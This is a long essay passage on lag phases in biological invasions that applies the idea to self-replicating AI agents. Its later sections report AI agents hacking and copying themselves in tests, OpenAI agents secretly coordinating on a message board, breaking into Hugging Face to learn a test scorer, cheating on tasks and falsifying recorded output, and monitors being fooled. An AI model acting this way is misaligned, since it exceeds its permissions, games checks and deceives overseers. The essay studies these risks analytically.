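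A standard plankton net is about 30 centimetres wide. Hauled up from a depth of 20 metres, it filters about 1.4 cubic metres of water, so at a density of 0.7 animals per cubic metre it catches one animal on average. If the animals are scattered at random, about 37% of hauls will catch none.

A long series of empty hauls is more informative. According to Spear and colleagues, the animal may have escaped as many as 200 sampling visits. If each visit had the same independent chance p of catching it, the probability of 200 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

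p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

Finding no spiny water fleas in 200 samples is compatible with a chance of up to 1.5% of catching one in each sample. The table converts this upper limit into numbers of animals in the top ten metres, assuming one standard haul per visit and evenly spread animals. It also shows how the numbers change if fewer of the samples count as evidence.

| Samples that could have revealed the animal | Highest plausible chance per sample | Animals in the lake |
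|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 4 million |
| 100, if half went into storage uncounted | 3.0% | 8 million |
| 50, if only half of those came from months when it was common | 5.8% | 17 million |

Two hundred empty hauls would therefore rule out a steady, evenly spread population of 280 million, but not one of several million. The population that could go undetected is probably larger than the table suggests, because spiny water fleas gather in swarms that drift with the wind. If a swarm is at the other end of the lake, three hauls from the same boat will all miss it, so they provide little more information than one.

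The October 2008 sample is consistent with this. If the whole lake had been like that one haul, its two animals would mean a density of about 1.4 per cubic metre, twice the threshold. The net could have passed through a small swarm, or the population could already have been growing. Walsh and colleagues suggest that 2008 may have been important to the animal's establishment or later increase.

Walsh, Pedersen and Vander Zanden (2018), in *Detecting species at low densities*, developed a general theory of how the chance of detection changes with abundance. In UW–Madison Center for Limnology's *Forget "Needle in a Haystack"* (2018), Walsh estimates that researchers would have needed hundreds or thousands of hauls to find the spiny water flea early on, but only about three once it was abundant. A net one metre wide would help considerably because it filters about eleven times as much water.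 Because the animal is most common in autumn, doubling the autumn samples would improve the odds as much as doubling samples all year.

### Populations that may or may not wake up

The Mendota case led Spear and colleagues to propose the concept of sleeper populations, which stay scarce and do little noticeable harm but could become invasive if their environment changes. The term describes a population rather than a species. The spiny water flea was already a notorious invader elsewhere when it was still scarce in Lake Mendota.

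A sleeper population can be easy to see. Cats lived on Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, for 60 years with only a minor effect on native birds. Then people introduced rabbits, which gave the cats more food, and the cats multiplied and wiped out two bird species. On Santa Cruz Island in California, fennel stayed sparse for over a century while livestock grazed there, then spread after people removed the animals.

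Spear and colleagues think that sleeper populations may be common. Most species are scarce in most places where they live and abundant in only a few, and a study they cite found the same pattern in aquatic invaders. Since surveys miss many scarce populations, invaders are probably more widespread than maps show.

It is much less clear how many of these populations could ever cause an outbreak. The definition requires that a population have the potential to become invasive, which nobody can confirm until it does. Almost all the populations in Spear and colleagues' long list of examples did break out. Populations that stayed rare or died out would be hard to find and would seldom be studied. Spear and colleagues ask how long scarce populations usually last before they erupt or disappear.

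Sometimes a survey does find a single animal, and biologists often dismiss such finds as strays. In 2017, researchers discovered one bloody red shrimp, a small invader from Eurasia, in the Duluth-Superior harbour on Lake Superior. The Alpena News' *Scientists find proof of invader established in Lake Superior* (2026) reports that researchers caught dozens there in summer 2025, including juveniles and pregnant females. The first shrimp may have belonged to a population already breeding, or it may have died without offspring before others arrived.

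### The dispute over California's fruit flies

The same uncertainty has affected pest control in California, where the Mediterranean fruit fly, or medfly, has appeared repeatedly. After each outbreak, an emergency campaign reduced the flies to undetectable numbers. One explanation is that the campaigns eradicated the flies and people later brought in new ones by accident. The entomologist James Carey argued instead that a small population had survived throughout and kept producing new outbreaks.

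If the flies keep arriving, the state should concentrate on inspecting ships and cargo. If they never left, inspections can't prevent the next outbreak, and spraying only where traps catch flies will leave others behind.

Spear and colleagues side with Carey because of where and when the flies turned up. A surviving population would produce repeated catches in the same areas. But travellers and parcels may also keep bringing infested fruit to the same neighbourhoods, so location alone can't settle the question. Empty traps can't settle it either, because a small population with a 1% chance of being caught in any week would escape the traps for two years about 35% of the time.

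Genetic comparisons can help, but they have a similar weakness. Flies from successive outbreaks should be closely related if they descend from one surviving population, but they may also be if they all came from the same country. Both explanations could be true, with a few survivors in some places and new arrivals in others.

### DNA in the water

Animals leave DNA in the water through skin, mucus and waste, so researchers can test a filtered water sample for a particular species without having to catch one. Spear and colleagues describe a Chicago waterway where this method, called environmental DNA testing, detected Asian carp after less than one person-day of work. Electrofishing, which stuns fish with an electric current, took 93 person-days to find one.

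A positive DNA test doesn't prove that a living population is present, since the DNA may have come from a dead fish or from water in a boat. Even a small false-positive rate matters when a species is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lakes contain an invader, and a test detects it in 90% of those lakes but gives a false positive in 1% of the others. It will find the invader in nine lakes and wrongly report it in about ten more. Repeating the test and looking for live animals can resolve most of these cases.

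DNA tests can also miss a species. Kontou and colleagues found no spiny water flea DNA in the mud of Otter Lake, Ontario, although nets had caught the animal there in 2005 and the mud contained its spines.

The extra warning from a more sensitive test depends on the kind of lag. A plant population that grows steadily by 20% a year takes about 25 years to increase a hundredfold, so a test a hundred times more sensitive would find it about 25 years sooner. In Lake Mendota, the rise from 0.7 to 300 animals per cubic metre took about nine doublings, probably within a single season. The same improvement in sensitivity would have detected that rise fewer than seven doublings earlier, giving at most a few months' notice of the outbreak. It might still have revealed years earlier that the animal was in the lake, so managers would have known about the risk but not which summer would trigger the outbreak.

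Finding a species is only part of the problem, as Sun and colleagues argue in their 2026 proposal on "dark invasions". They use the term for the parts of biological invasions that official records miss or misjudge, and they group the causes into six kinds of uncertainty:

- **Taxonomic:** people mistake the invader for another species or a native form.
- **Biogeographic:** nobody knows where the species is native.
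- **Detection:** surveys miss it.
- **Temporal:** its spread or its effects come late.
- **Impact:** nobody has measured the damage or traced it to the right species.
- **Regulatory:** laws and official lists leave it out.

Common reed in North America is an example of the first kind. The invading plants belong to the same species as the native ones, so the invasion went largely unrecognised until genetic work in 2002 distinguished the two. More surveys would not have helped, because people could already see the reeds.

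The spiny water flea involves at least three of these uncertainties. Nets missed it, it was probably scarce for years before it increased, and biologists are no longer sure that people brought it to North America. Wider nets and DNA tests can find scarce populations, but only older sediments and genetic comparisons with Eurasian animals are likely to show where the species came from. Grouping these problems under one name may remind officials that a list of known invaders is incomplete, but it doesn't show which gap to close first.

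## Self-replicating AI agents and the record of their spread so far

AI agents might one day spread as introduced species do. Perrigo (2026) made this comparison in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, after agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents have also copied themselves from one computer to another in laboratory tests. But as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population of agents outside human control, so there is no AI lag phase to study yet. The record so far is still evidence of how close agents have come to forming one, and it provides some basis for judging which causes of lags in plants and animals could apply to them.

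### What such a population would need

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or using websites. A rogue AI population would consist of agents that run and copy themselves outside the control of any developer or owner. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analyzed this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024).

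Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as if it were human. That is a fair complaint about many headlines, but a population of agents could meet the definition whatever their motives, just as cordgrass spread without any.

To copy itself, an agent needs its model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so an agent that breaks out of a test environment does not necessarily get its weights. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each running copy also needs a computer with powerful chips. A population of rogue agents would have to rent such computers, which requires income, or hack into them.

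A population of self-replicating agents grows only if each copy starts more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. Suppose each copy starts a new one every 20 days but lasts only 15 days. Each then leaves an average of 15/20 = 0.75 successors, and 100 copies dwindle to about 6 after ten generations. If copies last 30 days, each leaves an average of 1.5 successors, and 100 copies become about 5,800 after ten generations. Agents that can copy themselves may therefore die out, just as introduced animals can breed every year and still decline.

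### Copying in tests

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The group's agents broke into test computers, copied a model onto them and launched working replicas, some of which went on to do the same. Open-weight models could do this against simple targets, and the most advanced models succeeded more often. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

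A group led from Toronto followed in June with *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the group did 15 runs of a week each on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the agents gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied themselves to 20.4, with up to seven generations of copies. Growth from one machine to about 20 in a week means a doubling roughly every 1.6 days.

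That rate is little evidence of how fast the agents would spread on the open internet, because the researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose and did not try to make the agents hard to detect. The experiment resembles growing a plant in a greenhouse, away from the animals that would eat it.

The Palisade paper distinguishes agents that people release deliberately from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, and notes that the second kind faces additional barriers. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. Criminals could also accidentally start a rogue population by losing control of agents they released.

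### Unsanctioned action on a company's computers

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from each other. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents did. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on that investigation, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

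The number of agents on the board rose from one to more than 50 within hours and kept rising for three days. OpenAI had launched the new agents, including further batches on 10 and 11 July. In ecological terms, the increase came from immigration rather than reproduction, though it looks like a population explosion on a chart. Many of the new agents' runs ended on 12 July, and activity on the board had dropped steeply by the end of the next day.

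The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, much as the budgerigars of Tresco depended on people for food and shelter.

In early September, outside researchers reported that thousands of agents, probably OpenAI's, had used an obscure German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. A week later, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this remained unconfirmed, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to a particular company. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the researchers believed this swarm was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. It had permission to use the web, so it did not need to break out of anything.

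Those 14 websites held messages, but there is no sign that a model was running on any of them, so they are not comparable to 14 colonies of an invasive species.

Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. Scientific American describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities and pressed a software volunteer to approve malicious code, which the volunteer refused to do.

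The table separates these events from a true rogue population.

| Event | Who supplied the computers | Did agents copy the model? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of May and June 2026 | the researchers | yes | the end of the test |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | no report of it | many runs ended |
| Messages on public websites | probably OpenAI, in many cases | no report of it | not known |
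| Self-sustaining population | the agents, by renting or stealing | yes | no confirmed case |

### How close agents have come to a lasting population

METR's current assessments focus on what agents could do inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible but that the agents lacked the means to make them highly robust.

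METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

The July attack, which came after this assessment, broadly fits it. Hundreds of agents worked together for days without OpenAI's knowledge, but they were trying to pass a test, and their collaboration faded as their runs ended. METR had expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Since the attack, it has called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,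 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Other assessments agree that agents have not yet fully escaped. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI agents had already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps near. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Causing that would take far more than a few hundred agents running on stolen computing power, so the judgement doesn't rule out a small population.

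### A forecast of 100,000 by November

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the widely read *AI 2027* forecast of rapid AI progress, gives hypothetical numbers to compare with this record. In the scenario, a model capable of surviving on its own appears in early 2026, and somebody releases a similarly capable open-weight model about six months later. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately release copies with money to get started. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027.

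The scenario has almost no lag phase. If people launched 100 copies in June, reaching 100,000 in November would take about ten doublings, or one every 15 days. The next tenfold increase takes about as long as that thousandfold increase, so growth slows as the population gets larger.

Part of the scenario came true, since open-weight models could copy themselves between vulnerable computers by May 2026, roughly when the scenario required. Agents also misbehaved sooner than some forecasters expected. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Axios that he and his colleagues had "undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early". But nobody has reported a population of self-replicating agents anything like the one predicted.

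The scenario defines rogue agents broadly, which makes the comparison less exact. About 70% of them earn money, mostly for the people who launched them, and another 20% wage cyberwarfare with resources from governments. Some of these would hardly count as outside their owners' control. The remaining tenth would still be about 10,000 agents, some of them attacking power grids and water plants. A population like that would be hard to miss, but a few dozen agents running quietly on rented computers could easily escape notice.

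The most likely reason for the shortfall is that copying a model to a weakly defended machine is much easier than surviving for months while people try to shut it down. It's also possible that few people have tried to launch such agents, or that the agents they launched soon died out. Failed attempts would leave little evidence, as failed plant introductions do.

### Fixed costs and small numbers

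Nobody has observed a rogue AI population, so we can only infer what might keep one small from these incidents and from ecology. An Allee effect is an obvious possibility.

Some of a population's costs would hardly depend on its size. Agents might have to keep their software working, manage their money and replace the computers they lose, and ten copies could need almost as much of this work as a thousand. Suppose these costs come to $5,000 a month, and each copy earns $50 a month more than its own computing power costs. The population breaks even at

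5,000 / 50 = 100 copies.

Fifty copies would lose $2,500 a month in total, while 200 would make $5,000 and could pay for more copies. This is a strong Allee effect with a threshold of 100 copies.

There is some evidence that larger groups of agents do better. In the Toronto-led tests, individual break-ins often failed, but many copies kept trying until one succeeded. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that one self-replicating agent completed the full sequence of finding a weakness, gaining access and copying itself about 37% of the time. If five copies tried independently, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time. But identical copies tend to fail in the same way, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

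This is a weak Allee effect at most, because a single copy could still start a population in the tests. Difficulty finding mates holds back sparse colonies of gypsy moths, but it can't affect agents, because one copy is enough to produce the next, as with spiny water fleas that clone themselves.

People can also help agents past a threshold by giving them money, as they do in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*. Agents that run out of money don't necessarily die out for good. A stored copy of the weights costs almost nothing to keep, so someone could restart the population later, much as resting eggs in the mud of Lake Mendota can hatch after a bad year.

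Fixed costs could therefore make many early attempts fail, but they are unlikely to keep a surviving population small for long. The number of attempts also matters, since each one is another chance to cross the threshold. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, expects swarms hundreds of times larger than the one in July if companies automate AI research. Most of those agents would do their jobs, but if even a tiny share misbehaved, a population would have many more chances to become established.

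### Improvement by modification

A helpful mutation may take a very long time to appear in a small population of plants, and it can then spread only through the descendants of the plant that has it. AI agents can instead make a change on purpose, test it and pass it to every other agent at once.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation for Redwood Research, the agents in the July swarm found a general way to cheat on their tasks within four hours. Agents could benefit from one another's work without having to replicate. For example, the agent that set up the message board later handed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget.

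But agents can change some things far more easily than others. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, rogue agents can only train their model a little further or improve the software around it, and they remain much less capable than the models inside leading companies. A population that stays small because its tools are poor might fix them within days, but one whose model lacks the ability to plan or stay hidden may have to wait for somebody else to build a better model.

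Natural selection could also act on agents. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports on a 2026 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the study, any imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing will favour those that are better at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Selection among self-replicating agents would require differences that copies inherit. Exact copies of one model have the same weights, so selection could act only on differences in their tools, instructions or stored notes. Their uniformity is also a weakness, because a defence that stops one copy may stop them all. Selection would matter much more if agents altered their own weights or if many different models were spreading.

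### Combining parts from different systems

Brown anoles from separate islands had to meet and breed before their genes could combine. Agents can exchange parts more easily. An agent can keep its tools and notes while switching to a different model, or keep its model and copy another agent's tools. The Palisade paper suggests that agents might reduce the computing power they need by switching models or using more efficient software.

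Pooling discoveries helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt, one agent found a way to get files from the company's servers, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. They could share the method only because OpenAI's attempt to isolate them had failed. Keeping swarms apart could therefore limit what they achieve, just as keeping eastern and western purple loosestrife apart might prevent a further gain in vigour.

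The genetic comparison also fails because lizard colonies lose some of the vigour they gain by interbreeding, while a useful combination of software passes to every copy unchanged. In this respect, agents are more like common cordgrass, whose doubled chromosomes preserve its hybrid vigour. A new combination of software can still fail if its parts don't work together.

This makes a long wait for the right combination less likely than in animals, provided the parts exist and the agents can reach them. It would also be hard to prove afterwards that a combination had ended a lag, because a successful population would probably have picked up parts from many sources as it spread. Florida's anoles, similarly, may have mixed because they were spreading.

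### A new model as the trigger

A population might stay small until somebody released a more capable model, much as Florida's figs produced no seedlings until their wasps arrived. The July attack gives some support to this idea. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the weakness through which the agents escaped was not new, and the barrier had held against earlier models only because they gave up.

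The new model was probably not the only cause. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. If every task had been solvable, the same model might have caused much less trouble. As with the barnacles at Sylt, several changes happened at about the same time, and timing alone can't show how much each one mattered.

A small improvement in a model could turn a shrinking population of copies into a growing one. In the earlier example, copies that lasted 15 days left 0.75 successors each and died out. If a better model let them survive for 21 days, each would leave 1.05, and the population would slowly grow. Companies might see only a modest gain on their tests, without knowing that the population could now grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities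 most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The fig wasps arrived by accident, but a developer chooses when to release a new model and can test it first. An open-weight release is hard to reverse because people keep the copies they have downloaded. A model can also cause trouble before its release. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity in July, and the publicly known GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%.

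A capable new model might start a rogue population on the day of its release, even if none existed before. The wasps, by contrast, mattered only because the fig trees were already there. If no agents are running outside human control today, the present calm is the time before an introduction, not a lag phase, and is little evidence of how fast a population would grow once introduced.

### Poor detection

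The last possibility is that a population already exists and nobody has noticed it. Net samples missed the water fleas in Lake Mendota for years, and companies have been slow to notice their own agents' behavior. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Anthropic's earliest break-in took place in April, and the company found it only about three months later, when it reviewed old transcripts. By contrast, the UK institute's general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic during the test.

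The number of affected websites found, like the number of herbarium records, depended on how many people were looking. The list grew from one wiki to at least 14 sites in about a week because many more people had started searching. Some of the activity was months old by then; agents had edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times between May and July. A chart of sites by date of discovery would therefore show explosive growth in September, although much of the posting was already over.

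Unlike water fleas, agents can also hide their activity. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded output in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All of these were small experiments that were easy to notice. In an earlier assessment, METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth than at engineering. If their stealth improved, a population could grow larger before investigators could expect to notice it.

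Logs can date an AI agent's actions to the second, more precisely than lake mud can date a species' arrival, but they are expensive to read. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to examine roughly a week of activity, and had to rely on AI agents that often made mistakes. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

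Detection would be harder still outside a company. A METR researcher who spent time inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. Companies can read an agent's reasoning much as they could read those notes, because the agent runs on their computers. If a population of agents were spread over rented and stolen machines, nobody would have all the logs, and investigators would have to look for payments, network traffic and damage instead.

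## What the cases share and how much a quiet period tells

The table compares the six cases that have the fullest histories. The last column lists what an attentive observer could have noticed before the expansion phase.

| Case | What held numbers or range down | What ended the lag | Evidence for the cause | Visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth cordgrass, Willapa Bay | Mostly the slow-looking start of ordinary growth, plus a pollen shortage | Nothing sudden; patches widened and merged | Strong for the shortage, weaker for how much it mattered | Patches getting wider every year |
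| Three fig trees, Florida | No pollinating wasps | The wasps' arrival | Strong | Sterile fruit |
| Barnacle, Sylt | Cold winters, perhaps cool summers | A run of milder years | Moderate | Rising temperatures; deaths in cold winters |
| Purple loosestrife, North America | Not known | Not known; perhaps adaptation or changes in the landscape | Strong for adaptation in the far north, weak for the lag | Plants moving inland along canals and rivers |
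| Brown anole, Florida | Probably the sea around the Keys | Probably new introductions, perhaps mixing | Weak | Dense populations in the Keys |
| Spiny water flea, Lake Mendota | Warm summers | One cold summer after an early spring | Moderate | Two animals in a stored sample |

The cordgrass is the only case in which measurement alone could have produced a good forecast. It covered about 3 hectares in 1945, and growth of 12% a year would have brought it to 1,530 hectares by 2000. The actual figure was 1,670. The agreement is partly circular because the 12% comes from the same series of photographs as the areas, but two careful surveys in the 1940s and 1950s might have given much the same rate.

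Measuring would not have worked for the figs, because there were no wild seedlings to count. For the water flea, even good ecological knowledge was misleading. According to Spear and colleagues, Lake Mendota looked unsuitable because it is warm and rich in nutrients, while the animal prefers cold, unproductive lakes. Most summers fit that description, but one exception was enough for the water flea's numbers to surge.

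The evidence about causes is strongest where the trigger, or something like it, occurred more than once. Davis and colleagues added pollen to some cordgrass flowers and not to others, and wasps reached fig trees in Florida, Hawaii and Bermuda at different times. Lake Mendota had one outbreak after one cold summer, so researchers had to rely on a model.

All the species in the table eventually spread, which is why people studied them. Many species that never spread would have similar entries in the first two columns. *Ficus benjamina*, the most common fig in the Florida street survey, also lacked an established wasp. Judging a species that is quiet today requires knowing how many quiet species later spread.

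### What forty quiet years show

Under the "tens rule", roughly a tenth of introduced species get through each stage of an invasion, so about 10% of those that establish themselves would go on to spread. Spear and colleagues note that later estimates are as high as 25% for plants and insects and 50% for vertebrates.

Suppose also that, of the species that spread, 65% do so at once and 35% do so after a lag averaging 40 years. These figures are loosely based on Robeck and colleagues' plant records. Suppose too that a lag has the same chance of ending in any year, about 2.5%, so lag lengths follow an exponential distribution.

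Of 1,000 species, 100 will then spread, 65 of them at once. Of the 35 with a lag, a share of e^(−40/40) ≈ 37% will still be quiet after 40 years, which is about 13 species. The 900 that never spread will be quiet as well. The chance that a species still quiet after 40 years will spread is therefore

13 / (13 + 900) ≈ 1.4%.

For one species, a drop from 10% to about 1.4% is large. But a country with 1,000 species that have all been quiet for 40 years should still expect about 14 of them to spread, and the calculation doesn't identify which ones.

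The general formula is

P = pq / (pq + 1 − p),

where p is the chance of spread at the outset and q is the chance that a species that will spread has stayed quiet so far. In this example, p is 0.1 and q is 0.35 × e^(−T/40) after T years. If every species that spreads has a lag phase first, q is simply e^(−T/40). After ten quiet years q is then 0.78, and the chance of spread has fallen only to 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

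| Quiet years | Chance of spread if 35% of spreaders lag | Chance if all of them lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The first row applies as soon as it is clear that a species has not spread at once. In the middle column, the chance drops from 10% to 3.7% at that point and falls by less over the next 40 years. So the value of a quiet record depends heavily on how many invaders skip the lag phase, which ecologists have found hard to measure.

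Other plausible inputs give somewhat higher results. In *Lag times and invasion dynamics of established and emerging weeds*, Osunkoya, Lock and colleagues (2021) examined about 100 weeds in Queensland, Australia, and found lags in about 60% of them, averaging 46 years. With those figures, a species that has been quiet for 40 years has a 2.7% chance of spreading. But they measured lags using running totals of occupied map squares, which tends to find too many lags, and most of their species were already on the state's list of priority weeds. Raising the assumed share of species that spread from 10% to 25% has a larger effect, bringing the chance to 4.1%.

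The exponential distribution is also only approximate. With a mean of 40 years, its median would be 28, but Robeck and colleagues found a median of 34. A gamma distribution with that median, which has fewer very short lags, gives 1.6% instead of 1.4%, so the choice of distribution matters little here.

### Spread that nobody has noticed

The calculation so far assumes that people notice spread as soon as it begins. If they notice it ten years late, a species with 40 quiet years on record is known to have been quiet for only the first 30. Then q is 0.35 × e^(−30/40) ≈ 0.165, and the chance that the species is a present or future invader rises to 1.8%. Among 1,000 such species, about 14 are still in a lag phase and 4 are already spreading.

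It is worse if some invaders escape notice altogether. Suppose that surveys miss one spreading species in five, however long it has been spreading. A species that will spread, or already has, then looks quiet after 40 years with a probability of

0.129 + 0.2 × 0.871 ≈ 0.30,

where 0.129 is the chance that it is still in its lag phase or has yet to begin spreading. The overall chance becomes 3.3%. Of 1,000 species that look quiet, about 33 are present or future invaders, and 19 of those are spreading already. In that case better surveys would do more good than better forecasts.

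Late detection matters most when the record is short. If people need ten years to notice spread and a species arrived eight years ago, an invader and a harmless plant would look the same. The eight quiet years are therefore no evidence either way, and the chance that the species is an invader stays at 10%.

AI agents have a short record, but it already includes a case of late detection. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article about the German wiki that agents used as a message board, dates the start of the activity to May. The site's administrators began deleting strange pages in June, and agents made backup copies. Two outside researchers searching the web for traces of such activity did not find the edits, more than 15,000 of them, until the end of August. If a rogue AI population also took about three months to detect, the quiet period up to early December would show only that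 none was spreading in early September.

### When conditions change

A quiet period is evidence only about the conditions during it. Florida's laurel figs produced no seedlings for about sixty years, but without wasps, neither a future invader nor a harmless tree would have produced any. In the formula, q is therefore 1, and the estimated chance of spread does not change. Someone who used the 40-year average instead would have grown more confident each year that the figs were harmless, without learning how they would behave once the wasps arrived.

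A change in conditions can also make many invasions start sooner and at around the same time. Of the 14 future invaders among 1,000 quiet species, about 3 should start to spread in the next ten years if each lag still has a 2.5% chance of ending in any given year. If a warmer climate made lags end ten times as fast, about 13 would. Some of the other 986 species might also spread, since they were harmless only under the old conditions.

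A quiet period is stronger evidence that a species will stay rare if conditions varied widely during it. Forty years of rarity through droughts, floods, fires and several changes of land use tell us more than the same forty years in an undisturbed pasture. But the record may still lack a rare combination of conditions. Lake Mendota had four mild summers between 1996 and 2004 without an outbreak. The outbreak came in 2009, which had both a mild summer and an early spring.

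For AI, the conditions change with every stronger model. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks that make up autonomous replication: obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly. That finding was sound for those five models, but by May 2026, agents in Palisade's tests were completing the whole sequence against vulnerable machines.

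Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being able to sustain a rogue population, and that such a population would take six months on average to become visible. If the model can sustain one, the probability q of a quiet first month is e^(−1/6) ≈ 0.85, so after one quiet month the chance that it can is still 8.6%. Also counting the two quiet years before the model's release would give 0.17%, about fifty times too low.

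The earlier quiet is still informative because it partly reflects things that a new model leaves unchanged, such as how many people try to launch self-replicating agents and how quickly hosting companies shut down suspicious accounts. Conditions can also become less favourable to agents, for example when companies repair the weaknesses that agents exploited. But the main uncertainty is whether agents can survive unaided, and that ability also changes the most from one model to the next.

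### How much warning detection gives

If a population grows at a steady rate, the time between its discovery and the point where it does serious harm is

W = doubling time × log₂(H / D),

where H is the harmful size and D is the size at detection. The logarithm counts the doublings in between. A population found at 1% of its harmful size has log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 doublings to go. At the 19% yearly growth in the cordgrass simulation, numbers double every 3.98 years, so the warning is 3.98 × 6.64 ≈ 26 years. If numbers double weekly, it is 7 × 6.64 ≈ 46 days.

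| Population | Doubling time | Warning from 1% of harmful size |
|---|---|---|
| Cordgrass as photographed (12% a year) | 6.1 years | 41 years |
| Cordgrass in the simulation (19% a year) | 4.0 years | 26 years |
| Barnacles at Sylt after 1997 | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| Rogue agents in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* | 15 days | 100 days |
| Agents that double weekly | 7 days | 46 days |
| Agents in the Toronto-led tests | 1.6 days | 11 days |

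The last three rows are illustrations, since nobody has measured how fast agents would spread outside a test.

Better detection gives much less extra warning when growth is fast. A survey ten times as sensitive finds a population 3.3 doublings earlier, which is 13 years for cordgrass growing at 19% a year but 23 days for agents that double weekly. If 100,000 agents would do serious harm, even finding the very first one would leave less than four months at that weekly rate.

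Whether 46 days is enough depends on how fast people can respond. A company can switch off a rented computer in seconds, while the campaign against cordgrass in Willapa Bay took well over a decade. To shrink a cordgrass population that grows 19% a year, people have to remove more than 16% of it every year, whereas shrinking a population of agents that doubles weekly requires shutting down more than half of them every week, including copies on machines whose owners don't know they are there.

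Eradication also gets harder as an infestation grows. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* reports that success becomes unlikely once the search area exceeds 1,000 hectares, though conspicuous plants that mature late and leave few lasting seeds may be exceptions. For a manager who hopes to eradicate a weed, the harmful size in the formula may therefore be the size at which eradication stops being realistic, which the weed can reach long before it does much damage.

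The formula does not apply to a population before its trigger occurs, because that population isn't doubling. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison article, *Stories of Invasive Species Often Begin with Undetected "Sleeper Populations"*, Spear points out that finding an introduced species doesn't mean it arrived recently or that an invasion is imminent. The trigger could take a century to occur, and there may then be only one season of warning left.

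### The cost of treating every species as a threat

Because lags can be long, Crooks called for a "strict precautionary principle", under which people should assume that any invader could do harm and should not treat a long period of steady behaviour as a good guide to the future. Spear and colleagues took this to apply to every established population, including those that have been scarce for years.

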